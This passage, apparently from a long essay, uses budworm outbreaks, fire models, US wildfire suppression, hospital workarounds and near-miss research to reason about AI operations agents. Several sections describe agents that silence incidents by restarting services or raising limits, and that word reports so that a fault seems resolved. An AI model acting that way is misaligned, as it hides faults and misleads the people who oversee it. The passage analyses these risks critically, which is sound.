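This is because, in the model, spraying kills insects but also saves the foliage that lets them escape the birds. Ludwig and colleagues also track the trees' energy reserve, using the ratio of the energy budworm consume to the energy trees can produce. Trees cannot survive for long if this ratio exceeds 0.25, and in an uncontrolled outbreak it is about 0.71. Spraying can bring it below 0.25, but the equations then settle with at least half of a mature forest's foliage in place, which is almost exactly the point at which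 the birds lose control of the insects. The sprayed forest survives only with continued spraying, in what Ludwig and colleagues call a "perpetual outbreak".

This resembles the dependence on an outside helper that Meadows described, and in New Brunswick it soon proved insecure. *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design* (Clark, Jones and Holling, 1979) describes three years of work with the province's forest managers. During that time, findings about side effects and court rulings on liability turned insecticides from a grudgingly accepted tool into a political problem. The managers had wanted to reduce their stock of timber, which they thought was too large. The analysis showed that the stock was already badly depleted, and that every workable long-term policy required less harvesting, measures to raise the forest's yield, or both.

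Spraying does not account for all of the growth in budworm outbreaks. *A model of an Outbreak*, a set of online teaching notes, puts the area defoliated across Canada and Maine at 10 million hectares around 1910, 25 million around 1940 and 55 million around 1970. The last and largest outbreak came after spraying began, but the area had already more than doubled between the first two, before there was any such programme. There was also no similar unsprayed region to compare with New Brunswick. The same notes criticize this type of model for leaving out parasites and disease. The threshold in the model comes from the effect of natural enemies at low budworm densities, which Holling and colleagues list among three critical processes that were poorly understood.

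### Command and control

Two decades later, *Command and Control and the Pathology of Natural Resource Management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996) extended the argument to resource management in general. Command and control means finding a problem and applying a direct remedy to keep the outcome within set limits. Holling and Meffe argue that it suits well-defined, fairly simple problems, where effects are in proportion to causes. Managers get into trouble when they apply it to complex systems they understand poorly and expect equally predictable results. Their "Golden Rule" is that managers should preserve the critical types and ranges of natural variation. Clark and colleagues describe how institutions make matters worse when a long run of apparent success leaves them too inflexible to react to changing conditions.

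The rule does not specify which variation is critical. *Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) examines a version of that question with models of a lake, a fishery and a cattle pasture. Each has a threshold beyond which it changes to a worse state, and a manager who reduces fluctuations over a few years by reacting to a weighted average of the recent past.

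The lake model represents Lake Mendota in Wisconsin. Its water stays clear while less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus enter per square metre each year, and becomes permanently murky above 1.84 grams. The operator of a sewage plant makes small changes to its discharge to offset recent shocks. This reduces fluctuations in water quality that last less than about six years, but increases longer ones. Long fluctuations are more dangerous near a threshold, because several bad years in a row push a lake further than the same number of bad years separated by good ones. The managed lake leaves its clear state at a lower phosphorus load than the unmanaged one.

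The fishery collapses at a lower rate of harvest when the manager smooths the catch. In the pasture, grass disappears at a lower density of cattle when the manager steadies its supply by burning, cutting or poisoning woody plants. Carpenter and colleagues also tried the opposite strategy, allowing more year-to-year variation in the pasture and reducing the slow swings, and grass stayed plentiful at every cattle density they tested.

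The paper relates these results to a theorem about linear control systems, known as Bode's law or the waterbed effect. A controller that reduces variance at some frequencies raises it at others, and the total, measured as the logarithm of variance, stays the same. According to the paper, no theory as complete exists for nonlinear systems like these, and its findings rest on a small family of models. It also covers only systems already known to have alternative states. Even so, the lake is a striking case because the operator leaves the average discharge alone and changes only the pattern of fluctuations.

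Smoothing fluctuations also deprives managers of information. They see the ecosystem under fewer conditions, so they learn less about how it behaves. They also lose a warning sign, because fluctuations usually grow near a threshold. Carpenter and colleagues list these losses separately from the shift in the threshold, just as signal loss is separate from accumulation.

### Rare sparks and well-placed firebreaks

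Fire models show another way quiet periods can make later events worse. In the simplest model, trees appear one at a time on random empty squares of a grid. Now and then a spark lands on a random square, and if there is a tree on it, that tree burns along with every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. Malamud, Morein and Turcotte (1998) found in *Forest fires* that fire sizes in such a model and in real forests both approximate a power law, in which the number of fires falls by a constant factor each time their size grows by a constant factor, so there is no typical size. The model reaches this state from any starting point and without careful adjustment. Clar, Drossel and Schwabl (1996) review this property in detail in *Forest fires and other examples of self-organized criticality*.

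Rarer sparks mean larger fires because, over a long period, trees burn as fast as they grow. If 100 trees grow between one spark and the next, the average spark has to burn 100 trees. If sparks become ten times rarer, about 1,000 trees grow in each interval, and the average spark burns about 1,000. The total number of trees burned changes little, but the fires are fewer and larger. Fires spread further because the trees have had more time to grow into connected clusters, not because the sparks are more dangerous.

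This goes beyond suppression bias, because the severe events themselves become larger. Malamud and colleagues add that small and medium fires can be used to estimate the risk of large ones, so preventing the small fires also removes data for that estimate. Fire records are needed to test whether real forests behave like the grid.

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle proposed a different explanation for large losses, *highly optimized tolerance*, which concerns systems designed well for the shocks that usually occur. Suppose a strip of forest has 100 plots, a fire burns everything up to the nearest firebreak, and the owner can build only four firebreaks. If sparks land only in the left half, the best plan is to put one break in the middle and three to the left of it. The average fire then burns 12.5 plots, compared with 20 if the breaks are evenly spaced. But if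 sparks begin to land in the right half, each fire there burns 50 plots, while evenly spaced breaks would still limit it to 20.

Carlson and Doyle described such systems as robust yet fragile. Their argument holds without a hidden build-up or an ignorant manager, because the owner in the example used the available information correctly. Carpenter and colleagues describe a similar real case. Farmers in Australia's Goulburn–Broken catchment built an irrigation system well suited to swings in the market and climate for particular high-value crops. It also made the groundwater salty and brought the whole region close to a threshold. An operations agent tuned on a company's most common incidents could have the same weakness, particularly if the company stopped having its engineers prepare for other kinds.

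### What the results depend on

These models show that steady control can make a system fragile, but not how often it does. Apart from Carlson and Doyle's argument, they assume that something, such as foliage or connected trees, builds up slowly and makes a large event possible. They also assume a controller that responds to short-term symptoms and ignores the build-up. They therefore don't cover a manager who sprays but also thins the forest.

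The budworm and Carpenter models need a threshold as well, and critics object that many systems don't have one. In the budworm equation, if the food supply could support fewer than about 5.2 times *A* insects, the line could never cross the hump three times, and the population would rise smoothly as the forest grew. Ludwig and colleagues estimate the figure at between 50 and about 300, well within the range where a threshold exists, provided they have described the birds correctly. For another species, the same form of equation could have no threshold. Neglect would still do harm then, but trouble would grow gradually, the manager would get warnings in proportion to the danger, and reversing the damage would be about as easy as causing it.

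### Which assumptions fit software

Some software does have thresholds, and retries like those in the payment case can create one. In an invented example, a server can handle 100 requests a second, and customers' programs try each request up to three times. The server easily handles ordinary traffic of 60 requests a second. But if a brief fault makes every request time out, the same customers generate 180 attempts a second. If the server uses its capacity on attempts that the senders have already abandoned, it stays overloaded after the fault has gone. Below about 33 requests a second it would recover unaided, and above 100 it would always fail. Between those rates it can be either working normally or stuck in overload, the same pattern of two stable states as the budworm's. As traffic grows through that range, customers still see a working service, but a smaller disturbance can bring it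 down.

Slow build-ups are also common. Traffic rises, database tables grow, and latent faults accumulate when nobody repairs them. Some mitigations clear a build-up, and others let it continue. Restarting the payment service empties its memory, so it removes that particular build-up as a small fire removes fuel. An agent that raises the memory limit each time the leak reaches it is more like the sprayers in New Brunswick, because the alerts stop while the cache keeps growing. Eventually the machine runs out of memory and other programs on it fail too.

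A small fire burns the trees that would have fed a larger one, and a budworm outbreak kills the trees that supported it. A software incident, by contrast, leaves the latent fault that caused it in the code. It only prompts somebody to look, and that person may do nothing. The ecological case for tolerating small disturbances therefore applies to software only to the extent that people respond to incidents by fixing the faults.

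The waterbed effect is also a doubtful fit. It describes a controller that continuously adjusts a linear system, whereas a root-cause repair removes a source of trouble without obviously moving it to another timescale. An agent that constantly adjusts the number of servers in response to recent traffic is a closer match, and it is worth testing whether such an agent produces slower and larger swings.

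Engineers also have options that foresters lack. They can cap retries, which removes the threshold in the server example, whereas nobody can change how much a bird eats. They can also overload a copy of a service on purpose to find out where it fails. An operations agent can often observe the slow variable by reading table sizes, traffic trends and its own history of restarts. In Microsoft's demonstration, the agent treated an earlier restart as a reason to restart again, which suggests that an agent with access to this history must also treat repetition as a reason to look for a cause. Even then, it can track only quantities that somebody has thought to measure, which do not include combinations of latent faults that have never occurred together.

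## What a century of wildfire suppression shows

The United States has tried for more than a century to put out nearly every forest fire while it is still small. This policy is a large, real-world example of managers quickly removing visible trouble in a way that may let its cause build up. The forests are well studied, partly because old trees carry scars that researchers can date to the year of each fire. The evidence supports some of the worry about operations agents, but the damage from suppression depends heavily on the kind of vegetation.

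### From the Big Burn to managed fire

Much of the Southeast and the inland West once had open forests of fire-resistant pines with grass beneath them. Frequent low fires kept them that way (Arno, 2017). In the 1880s, before the United States had forest reserves or an agency to manage them, advocates of "light burning" argued in print for setting such fires on purpose. Foresters now call this prescribed burning.

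The US Forest Service committed to suppressing wildfires after the Big Burn of 1910, which covered more than 3 million acres along the Montana–Idaho border in 36 hours, killed at least 85 people and destroyed five towns, according to reporting by Chaney, Alonzo and colleagues (2026). In 1935 the agency told its crews to aim to control every fire by 10 a.m. on the day after someone reported it. Foresters also called this the "first burning period" policy (Earl Loveridge, *The Fire Suppression Policy of the U.S. Forest Service*, 1944). The aim was to stop a fire before the heat of a second day could spread it. In 1940 the agency added smokejumpers, who parachute in to reach remote fires in time.

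By the 1960s, researchers had noticed that fuel was building up in forests where crews kept putting fires out. Decades of rising spending had also failed to reduce the damage. The National Park Service changed its policy in 1968. In 1970, according to Forest History Today (2014), the Forest Service's region for Montana and northern Idaho began looking at ways to let some lightning fires burn in wilderness. The Forest Service relaxed the 10 a.m. rule in 1971 and dropped it in 1978.

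Practice changed less than official policy. A veteran firefighter told Chaney and colleagues that the Forest Service still extinguishes more than 95% of the fires in its forests. Letting a fire burn remained an exception that required mild weather and a willing manager.

Grist (2026) describes one such exception. In August 2023, lightning started fires in two dozen places in California's Six Rivers National Forest. Dan Dallas, the incident commander, had returned to some places as many as four times to protect them from new fires, and had concluded that he was only "deferring risk". This time rain had fallen and the mornings were foggy, so Dallas and the local managers let the fires creep along the forest floor. The fires burned about 50,000 acres of fuel that would otherwise have remained the next summer.

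### Full suppression returns

In a memo of 8 April 2026, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum told fire leaders to begin the season with "the presumption of a full suppression strategy applied to every wildfire" on the department's land, as Richards (2026) reported in *Burgum's wildfire mandate*. The memo also restricts prescribed burning once the season becomes busy, requiring express approval from a regional fire chief at the third of five national alert levels. The Forest Service, which belongs to a different department, adopted full suppression too, although its chief, Tom Schultz, says it has not revived the 10 a.m. deadline.

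Officials defend the policy mainly on the grounds that low snowpack and hot, dry conditions in the West could quickly make a small fire dangerous (Richards, 2026, *Trump's fire chief defends crackdown on letting wildfires burn*). Schultz told Congress that keeping fires small protects firefighters and communities and saves money. Brian Fennessy, who heads the Interior Department's new Wildland Fire Service, likes the order's clarity but doesn't present it as a lasting solution. "We're not going to suppress our way out of this situation," he said, calling for far more work to reduce fuel (Woodhouse, 2026, *As potentially significant season kicks off*).

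Dave Calkin, a fire scientist who spent more than two decades at the Forest Service, told Woodhouse that the country had tried this for a hundred years and that its failure had caused the present crisis. Calkin argues that more suppression leaves more fuel, which makes the next fire harder to stop. The two positions are less opposed than they sound. Putting out a fire in a dry August can be right for that August, but it leaves fuel for a later season, when officials will have the same good reason to put fires out.

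By August 2026, the government had counted more than 53,000 wildfires and 8 million burned acres, about 3 million acres above the average of the past decade. It would be wrong to blame this on the new policy, because fuel builds up over decades and the fires that crews put out in the spring could have added only a few months' worth. Crews were already stopping the great majority of fires before the policy changed. Nearly 73% of the Intermountain West was also in severe to exceptional drought.

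A good fire year is equally weak evidence that full suppression works. Schultz (2026) credits "clear priorities and focused implementation" for 2025, when national forests had the most fire starts since 2016 but burned acreage was nearly half the ten-year average. Yet USDA (2026), the department that contains the Forest Service, describes full suppression in 2026 as a continuation of its existing strategy. A good year and a bad year under much the same strategy reflect the weather more than the strategy. Critics object more plausibly that, in the short term, fighting every remote fire exhausts crews that towns need. Testing this would require counting the crews that worked on harmless fires while requests for crews on dangerous fires went unfilled.

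The incentives closely resemble those in the capability trap. Congress supplies emergency money for firefighting as needed, while fuel reduction has a fixed budget. Annual firefighting spending has risen from about $450 million in the 1990s to well over $3 billion. Often the same employees do both jobs. One specialist told Grist that preparation for burns nearly stops for four to six months of the year while staff are away fighting fires. Calkin says a manager who lets a fire burn is responsible if it goes wrong, but "I'd never get credit for it" if the burned ground later saves something important. Repenning and Sterman make nearly the same complaint in the title of their paper on factories, "Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened."

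### Two mechanisms

Suppression can make fires worse in two ways. The better known is fuel accumulation. A light fire burns dead needles, branches and saplings. If crews put it out, that fuel stays and more builds up, so a later fire burns hotter and can climb through the young trees into the crowns of the old ones. The effect takes years to develop and occurs only in vegetation where light fires would otherwise have burned often.

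The other is suppression bias. Crews can easily stop a fire creeping through damp undergrowth but can do almost nothing about one that a strong wind drives through the treetops, so the fires that remain are the extreme ones. This happens immediately and would happen even if no fuel accumulated.

In an invented example, 1,000 acres would burn in a year without fire crews, 800 mildly and 200 severely. Crews prevent 90% of the mild burning and 20% of the severe burning, leaving 80 acres that burn mildly and 160 that burn severely. The severe share is now 67% instead of 20%, although the area that burns severely is a fifth smaller. Someone who looked only at the average fire would think the forest had become much more dangerous.

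### Simulating suppression bias

The two mechanisms are hard to separate in real landscapes, because almost no forest is free of suppression and records of small fires are poor, so Kreider, Higuera and colleagues (2024) used a simulation in *Fire suppression makes wildfires more severe*. Each simulated fire starts on a random day of a 150-day season and spreads as an ellipse, at a speed that depends on wind, moisture and fuel. Kreider and colleagues ran each fire under five different responses, keeping the weather and fuel the same.

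One response is to do nothing. In three others, called Moderate, High and Maximum suppression, crews reach the fire after four hours, two hours and one hour respectively. Their chance of containing it depends on its size and intensity when they arrive. If it escapes, they hold back part of each day's spread, but that part shrinks towards zero as the fire becomes more intense. The fifth response, *progressive* suppression, reverses the usual priorities. Crews make no initial attack, let mild fire spread fairly freely and work harder against more intense fire, until it is too intense for suppression to work.

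The simulation covered 25 levels of dryness with fuel held constant, and then 25 levels of fuel with dryness held constant. Each range represents 240 years of change. With 1,000 ignitions, five responses and 40 repetitions, this came to 5 million fires for each range.

Under Maximum suppression, the share of a fire that burned at high severity was on average more than twice as large as with no suppression. Mean severity rose by 0.21 on a scale from 0 (unburned) to 3, an increase that climate change would take 102 years to produce without suppression. In the runs that varied fuel, mean severity rose by 0.22, which equals the effect of 102 years of fuel accumulation. The bias produces these increases in one season.

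| Result in the simulation | No suppression | Maximum | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years for burned area to double as the climate dries | 39 | 14 | 44 |
| Years for burned area to double as fuel builds up | 94 | 19 | 133 |

Progressive suppression also reduced the share burned at high severity, by 17% on average across the dryness range and 15% across the fuel range.

Maximum suppression still reduces the total area burned in the simulation. Burned area grows faster in percentage terms because it starts from a much smaller base and because crews lose control of more fires as conditions worsen. The simulated fires are independent of one another, so a fire that crews stop leaves no extra fuel for the next, and suppression can only reduce burning. The higher severity therefore comes from losing the mild burning, as in the invented example, and doesn't imply that more land burns severely.

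The comparison with a century of climate change assumes the pace of warming in a high-emissions scenario. If the climate dries more slowly, the same rise in severity equals more years of climate change. The comparison with fuel also depends on one estimate of how fast dead wood builds up.

The simulation probably overstates how much suppression concentrates burned area in the largest fires. With Maximum suppression, the largest 1% of fires accounted for 91% of the burned area, close to the 98% in US records. With no suppression, they accounted for 4%. The simulated land has continuous fuel and no natural barriers, so an unsuppressed fire burns until the weather stops it. Most fires therefore probably grow large, which reduces the share burned by the largest 1%. In the real forests that Malamud and colleagues studied, fire sizes varied enormously.

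*How Fire History, Fire Suppression Practices and Climate Change Affect Wildfire Regimes* (2013), a simulation study of Mediterranean landscapes, was more favourable to suppression. It found that strong, active firefighting reduced burned area by up to 89% and also lowered the share burned by large fires. Suppression shifts burning towards large fires when crews can't stop the fires that would become large. Kreider and colleagues assume that crews nearly always fail to do so in extreme weather, which fits US experience.

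The bias does harm even where severe burning doesn't increase. Plants adapted to light fire lose the conditions they need, and forests lose the clearing that light fire did without human work. Kreider and colleagues point out that people who see only disastrous fires have little reason to tolerate mild ones, which leads to more suppression.

### What tree scars show

A light fire scars a tree's trunk without killing it, and the growth rings around the scar show when the fire happened. Parks and colleagues (2025), in *A fire deficit persists across diverse North American forests*, compared such scars at more than 1,800 sites in the United States and Canada with maps of modern fires. In 2020, a record year by modern standards, fire burned 6% of the sites, which was the yearly average before 1880. In 1748, the highest year, it burned 29%.

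Forests at these sites therefore burn much less often than they used to, despite the recent increase. Parks and colleagues add, however, that there is abundant evidence that the severity of modern fires is unprecedented and is destroying forests. *Recent high-severity wildfires in a dry-conifer landscape are unprecedented over five centuries* (2026) reached the same conclusion for one landscape, the Jemez Mountains of New Mexico, using records from 1,240 scarred trees at 110 sites.

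Fuel accumulation predicts this pattern of less fire than in the past and more severe fire when it comes. Suppression bias predicts it too, and a hotter climate could account for the severity, so the pattern alone cannot show how much each contributes. The Forest Service also did not cause the whole deficit. The baseline ends in 1880, 55 years before the 10 a.m. rule, and the loss of Indigenous burning also removed fire from these forests, while livestock ate the grass that used to carry it. The scar method is limited because scars form on trees that survive. It works best in forests that used to burn lightly, where the fuel argument is also strongest.

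### The California dispute

Chaparral is a dense evergreen shrubland that covers many hillsides in southern California and, across the Mexican border, in Baja California. The vegetation is similar on both sides, but southern California has suppressed fires while Baja California has had little or no fire control. The geographer Richard Minnich used the border as a natural experiment and showed in a 1983 paper that fire sizes differed between the two sides over a nine-year period. USGS's *Fire Mosaics in Southern California and Baja California* (2011) summarizes the paper.

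Minnich argues that free-burning fires create a patchwork of shrubs of different ages. Recently burned patches have little fuel, so the next fire stops when it reaches one. Suppression lets all the patches age until one fire can cross them all. Minnich and Franco-Vizcaíno (2009) add in *A probabilistic view of chaparral and forest fire regimes* that fires in California once burned for months in mostly normal weather, as they still do in Baja California. If crews put out the fires that start on ordinary days, only those that start on the worst days will spread, an effect also known as suppression bias.

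Jon Keeley, an ecologist at the US Geological Survey, rejects the fuel explanation. Southern California's biggest fires come with the Santa Ana winds, which blow hot, dry air from the interior towards the coast. Keeley and Fotheringham (2001) found no evidence that fire policy had created this pattern. They attribute the growing losses of life and property to more people living where the fires burn. Large fires also occurred before the policy. In September 1889, two decades before the Big Burn, a San Bernardino newspaper described days of destructive fires across three counties.

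Keeley and Zedler (2009), in *Large, high-intensity fire events in Southern California shrublands*, also dispute the patchwork itself. Even if older shrubs burn more easily, grid models of fire spread produce a realistic patchwork only when something severely limits the size of each fire and ignitions are extremely common. A strong wind removes that limit on size because it can drive a fire through young shrubs as well as old ones.

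An obvious weakness of the cross-border comparison is that the two sides differ in more than fire policy. Minnich and Bahre (1995), in *Wildland Fire and Chaparral Succession Along the California Baja-California Boundary*, studied shrubs on either side of a fence that had divided once-uniform vegetation since about 1900. But people on the two sides may graze different numbers of animals, start different numbers of fires and build in different places. Nine years is also a short time to observe rare, very large fires.

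Keeley has the stronger argument about fuel. The fires of 1889 show that disastrous chaparral fires can happen without decades of suppression, but suppression could still affect how often they happen. Minnich could also be right about weather even if fuel hardly mattered.

### Other places where fuel explains less

Some forests, including many at high altitude and much of the Canadian north, naturally burn rarely but in severe crown fires. A century of suppression may have removed few fires from a forest that would have burned only once in two centuries. Critics of the fuel argument say foresters extended it from open pine forests to places where it fails.

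Even in the north, researchers disagree about how much a forest's age affects its risk of burning. Parisien and colleagues (2020), in *Fire deficit increases wildfire risk for many communities in the Canadian boreal forest*, found that about 74% of communities there are surrounded mostly by older forest, with no more than a tenth of the surrounding forest burned in the past 30 years. They treat this as a danger because they expect recently burned forest to slow a fire. Others argue that age makes little difference to whether these forests burn.

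Pine forests also do not always grow dense without fire. The 2025 review *Trends and Gaps in Prescribed Burning Research* describes one study in which unburned ponderosa pine had filled with saplings, and another in which it had stayed open for a long time without fire. Differences in logging or grazing seem to explain the conflicting findings. In the Great Basin and Sonoran deserts, the problem is too much fire, because invasive grasses carry flames among native plants that never adapted to fire.

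### What prescribed burning and thinning achieve

If fuel is the cause, removing it should make later wildfires milder. *Tamm review* (Davis, Peeler and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 40 studies from the western United States. Each study compared how severely a real wildfire burned forest that had been treated to reduce fuel and untreated forest that was nearby or otherwise comparable. The main analysis covers pine and mixed-conifer forests that used to burn fairly often.

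| Earlier treatment | Average reduction in wildfire severity | Statistically distinguishable from no effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Thinning, then prescribed burning | 72% | Yes |
| Thinning, then burning or removing the cut material | 62% | Yes |
| Prescribed burning alone | 62% | Yes |
| Thinning alone | 27% | No |
| An earlier wildfire | 25% | No |

In 40% of the observations, thinning alone was followed by a more severe wildfire than in the untreated forest. Crews cut small trees so that flames can't climb into the canopy, but if they leave the cut branches on the ground, the fuel is still there. Someone who checks the work only by counting trees would think this partial repair was complete.

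Treatments also become less effective with age. They reduced wildfire severity by 66% on average if the fire came within ten years, and by 28% if it came later. The second figure may be too high, because some studies mixed old and new treatments. Davis and colleagues found no sign that treatments worked less well in severe fire weather, which weakens the claim that fuel hardly matters in extreme conditions. That finding comes from conifer forests and may not hold in chaparral.

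All these figures describe what happens inside a treated area. It is much less clear whether treatments protect a whole landscape. *Landscape-level effectiveness of fuel treatments* (Choi, Lagos and colleagues, 2026) describes existing results as mixed or inconclusive. *Trends and Gaps* reports one analysis that found prescribed burning slightly protected houses, and another, using the full dataset, that found it made losing a house more likely.

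Prescribed fires can also escape, and they produce smoke. *Prescribed fire is unlikely to reduce net PM2.5 emissions in most locations* (2026) concludes that burning usually adds more fine smoke particles than it prevents, because most treated land is not reached by a wildfire before the treatment wears off. In much of the western United States, burning could reduce these particles overall only if every other factor was favourable. The reasons to burn there are to save forests, make wildfires easier to control, and spread the smoke over days when people can prepare for it.

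The scale of the work is also a problem. The Forest Service burned about 1.2 million acres in 2025, down from 2.2 million in 2024. The agency blames dry weather, especially in the Southeast. Staff cuts also contributed, according to research cited by Grist. The agency manages almost 200 million acres, according to OPB's *New burn bans and Trump's battle with immigration and DEI are impacting forest fires* (2026). At the 2025 rate, a decade of burning would cover about 6% of that land if no acre were burned twice, and by then the first treatments would be losing their effect. Much of the land doesn't need burning, but the agency's deputy fire director says it should be doing between two and ten times more fuel reduction.

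### What carries over to operations agents

Suppression bias applies to AI agents almost unchanged, because it requires only that someone stops easy cases more often than hard ones. The average incident that reaches a person becomes more severe on the day the agent starts work, before new faults have had time to accumulate, so that average is a poor measure of how fragile the service is. The absolute number of severe incidents is a better measure, because an accumulation of harmful faults should eventually increase it and bias alone doesn't. But that number can also rise in a company's records because releases or traffic have grown, just as drought can make one fire season worse than another.

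The same incentives apply to AI agents. A company that pays for whatever its agent needs during an incident but limits the time for repairs would repeat the imbalance in American forestry, which funds firefighting more freely than fire prevention.

Fuel accumulation is a much weaker analogy. Fuel grows by itself and foresters can't stop it growing, so a forest agency that does nothing falls further behind every year. Software faults mostly arrive when somebody changes something, such as the code, a setting or another service the software relies on, although tables fill up and security certificates expire even if nobody touches the system. A company can slow the arrival of new faults by testing its changes better or making fewer of them.

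Repairs also last longer in software than in forests. A treated forest loses much of its protection after ten years, while a limit on the payment service's cache keeps working until somebody removes it. One correction also reaches every server that runs the code. A company that has neglected its faults for years can fix them one at a time and keep the benefit of each fix. It can also cause failures in a controlled test, the closest equivalent to a prescribed burn, and stop the test if it goes badly.

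The California dispute suggests that the worry may not apply equally to every service. Some services may resemble the old pine forests, where frequent small incidents lead engineers to faults that would otherwise combine into something worse. Others may be closer to chaparral, where disasters come from an outside shock, such as a power failure or a sudden surge in traffic, that would overwhelm the service however its small incidents had been handled. An agent that silences small incidents could do serious harm in the first kind of service and very little in the second, so evidence from one kind wouldn't settle the question for the other.

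Latent faults in software can be harder to find than fuel in a forest. Foresters can measure the dead wood in an unburned stand, but a latent fault may look like any other line of code until it causes an incident, which shows roughly where to look. Putting out a small fire leaves fuel in place but hides very little about where it is, whereas silencing a small incident can hide the only clue to a fault. The history of wildfire is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the loss of such clues could do.

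## Studies of people at work

The feedback models predict that people who can patch a problem quickly will do so, and that those who could remove its cause won't hear about the problem. Field researchers have seen both patterns in hospitals and factories. The evidence that working with AI also erodes people's skills is newer and more mixed.

### Nurses who work around problems

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 failures, about one every 75 minutes. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication for an entire shift. The other 166 were what they call problems, where something the nurse needed was missing, broken or late, or something else got in the way.

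For 93% of the problems, the nurses got what they needed and went back to their patients, without telling anyone or looking into the cause. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, walked to another unit and took several sets from its supply. Her patients got clean beds, but nobody responsible for linen learned about the shortage, and the other unit was now closer to running out.

Only 7% of the nurses' responses drew anyone's attention to the underlying cause. Tucker and Edmondson counted any response that told the department responsible, whether or not anything changed. In one such case, an intensive-care nurse had wrongly left a specialized bed on the oncology ward when a child was transferred there. The oncology nurse returned the bed and phoned the intensive-care manager to prevent a repeat, first explaining that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

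The worked example of latent faults assumed that people repair the cause after 20% of the incidents they see. For these nurses the share was probably below 7%, because reporting a problem doesn't always lead to a repair. If on-call engineers behave similarly, an operations agent could match them without a good record of repairing causes.

The nurses worked hard and could handle most of the problems they met. Nine out of ten of those observed for a full shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average, and most problems were simple, such as a regular meal delivered to a diabetic patient. Tucker and Edmondson blame the workarounds on three things that hospitals value: nurses take personal responsibility for whatever comes up, units run with no spare staff, and managers leave capable nurses to run things themselves. Seven of nine nurses said they found working around an obstacle gratifying.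 In the interviews, 70% said they believed their manager expected them to cope alone, and asking for help could look like incompetence.

When nurses work around problems competently, managers don't learn about them. A manager sees patients getting their care and hears no complaints, just as in a unit without problems. According to the Harvard Gazette (2002), Tucker found that the most experienced nurses were especially deft at solving problems and moving on, so their skill made managers even less likely to hear about problems. The workarounds still took time, which Tucker and Edmondson put at 33 minutes per eight-hour shift.

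The study is limited because one small hospital supplied about a third of the observation time and the observers did not track individual problems over weeks or months. They showed that nurses left the causes of problems in place, which is the first step towards accumulation, but not that the number of causes grew.

Unlike a busy nurse, an operations agent can file a report after every restart with almost no effort, and it has no reputation to protect. But somebody still has to act on the reports. One nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

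### Factories that blamed their workers

Repenning and Sterman developed their account of the capability trap partly from interviews with 56 people at a US carmaker's electronics division. The interviews covered two improvement programmes under the same executive, one that succeeded and one that mostly failed.

The successful programme dealt with half-finished parts. The division's plants kept large stocks of them between machines so that a breakdown at one machine wouldn't stop the next. But the stocks also delayed the discovery of defects, because a machine could produce many defective parts before anyone further down the line used one. Whenever materials managers reduced the stocks, shortages idled machines and plant managers demanded the stocks back.

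The executive, then the division's new head of manufacturing, had his staff trace one product through a plant. It took 18 days to make, and people or machines were adding value to it for only 0.5% of that time. After the plants began to measure how long parts sat waiting as well as how much they produced, average production time fell from about 15 days in 1988 to less than one in 1995, and quality improved. Like an agent's restarts, the stocks of waiting parts had kept output steady but hidden the problems that threatened it.

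The other programme aimed to speed up product development. The executive, who now ran the whole division, asked for a 50% increase in throughput within two years, and the company started many new projects in anticipation of the increase. Managers blamed the disappointing results on the engineers. One manager called them undisciplined by training and described "a Wild West culture". The engineers said they'd had no time to take the courses or learn the tools. One engineer described a team that worked from seven in the morning until eight at night, and at weekends. To meet their deadlines, engineers took shortcuts while appearing to follow the new process. When managers found out, they concluded they had been right about the engineers and monitored them more closely.

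Such pressure also taught people to hide faults. Repenning and Sterman report that engineers at one company had the motto "never reveal you have a problem until you also have the solution." At another, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because they all hid known defects, hoping someone else's would come to light first. Companies can therefore lose early evidence of faults, even without automation, by rewarding people for appearing to be on schedule.

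In 1991, the chemicals company Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Repenning and Sterman trace the pattern to cost cuts in the industry that began with the 1973 oil crisis and pushed plants into the capability trap.

A Du Pont team built a role-playing game in which employees ran a simulated plant and found that more maintenance made results worse before it made them better. At plants that adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by 20% on average, while they rose by 7% at 23 similar plants that didn't. The time between pump failures also grew faster at the participating plants. Nobody assigned plants to the programme at random, so those with the keenest staff or the best management may have joined first.

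British Petroleum's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but the programme survived because managers had already seen this happen in the game. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team spent two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Some of its members had known about the waste for eight years and already knew how to fix it. The Lima figures have no comparison group, and BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, which gave those who stayed an unusually strong reason to improve it.

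The butane case shows that better diagnosis is not always enough. The team already knew the cause, so even a perfect report from an agent would have told them nothing new.

### Lucky escapes

People also fail to act on a warning when it looks like a success. A near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but by chance did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers evaluate near misses as successes and so feel safer, even when the statistical risk is the same. To separate this feeling from the facts, in one experiment they gave two groups the same data on failures, and gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses.

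With Matthew Cronin, they later found the same effect in people facing natural hazards. Risk professionals and members of the public who had experienced a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane took fewer precautions, according to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. In another paper, they concluded that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate later danger and make riskier decisions. The security writer Bruce Schneier quotes that paper's abstract in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015).

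AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* describes how people can read the same event as "resilient", meaning that good work prevented the accident, or "vulnerable", meaning that only luck did. An agent that restarts the payment service just before customers notice has created a near miss, and the wording of its report will influence how people interpret the event. "Memory alert resolved automatically" encourages the resilient reading, while "Fourth restart this month, cause unknown, outage about ten minutes away" encourages the vulnerable one.

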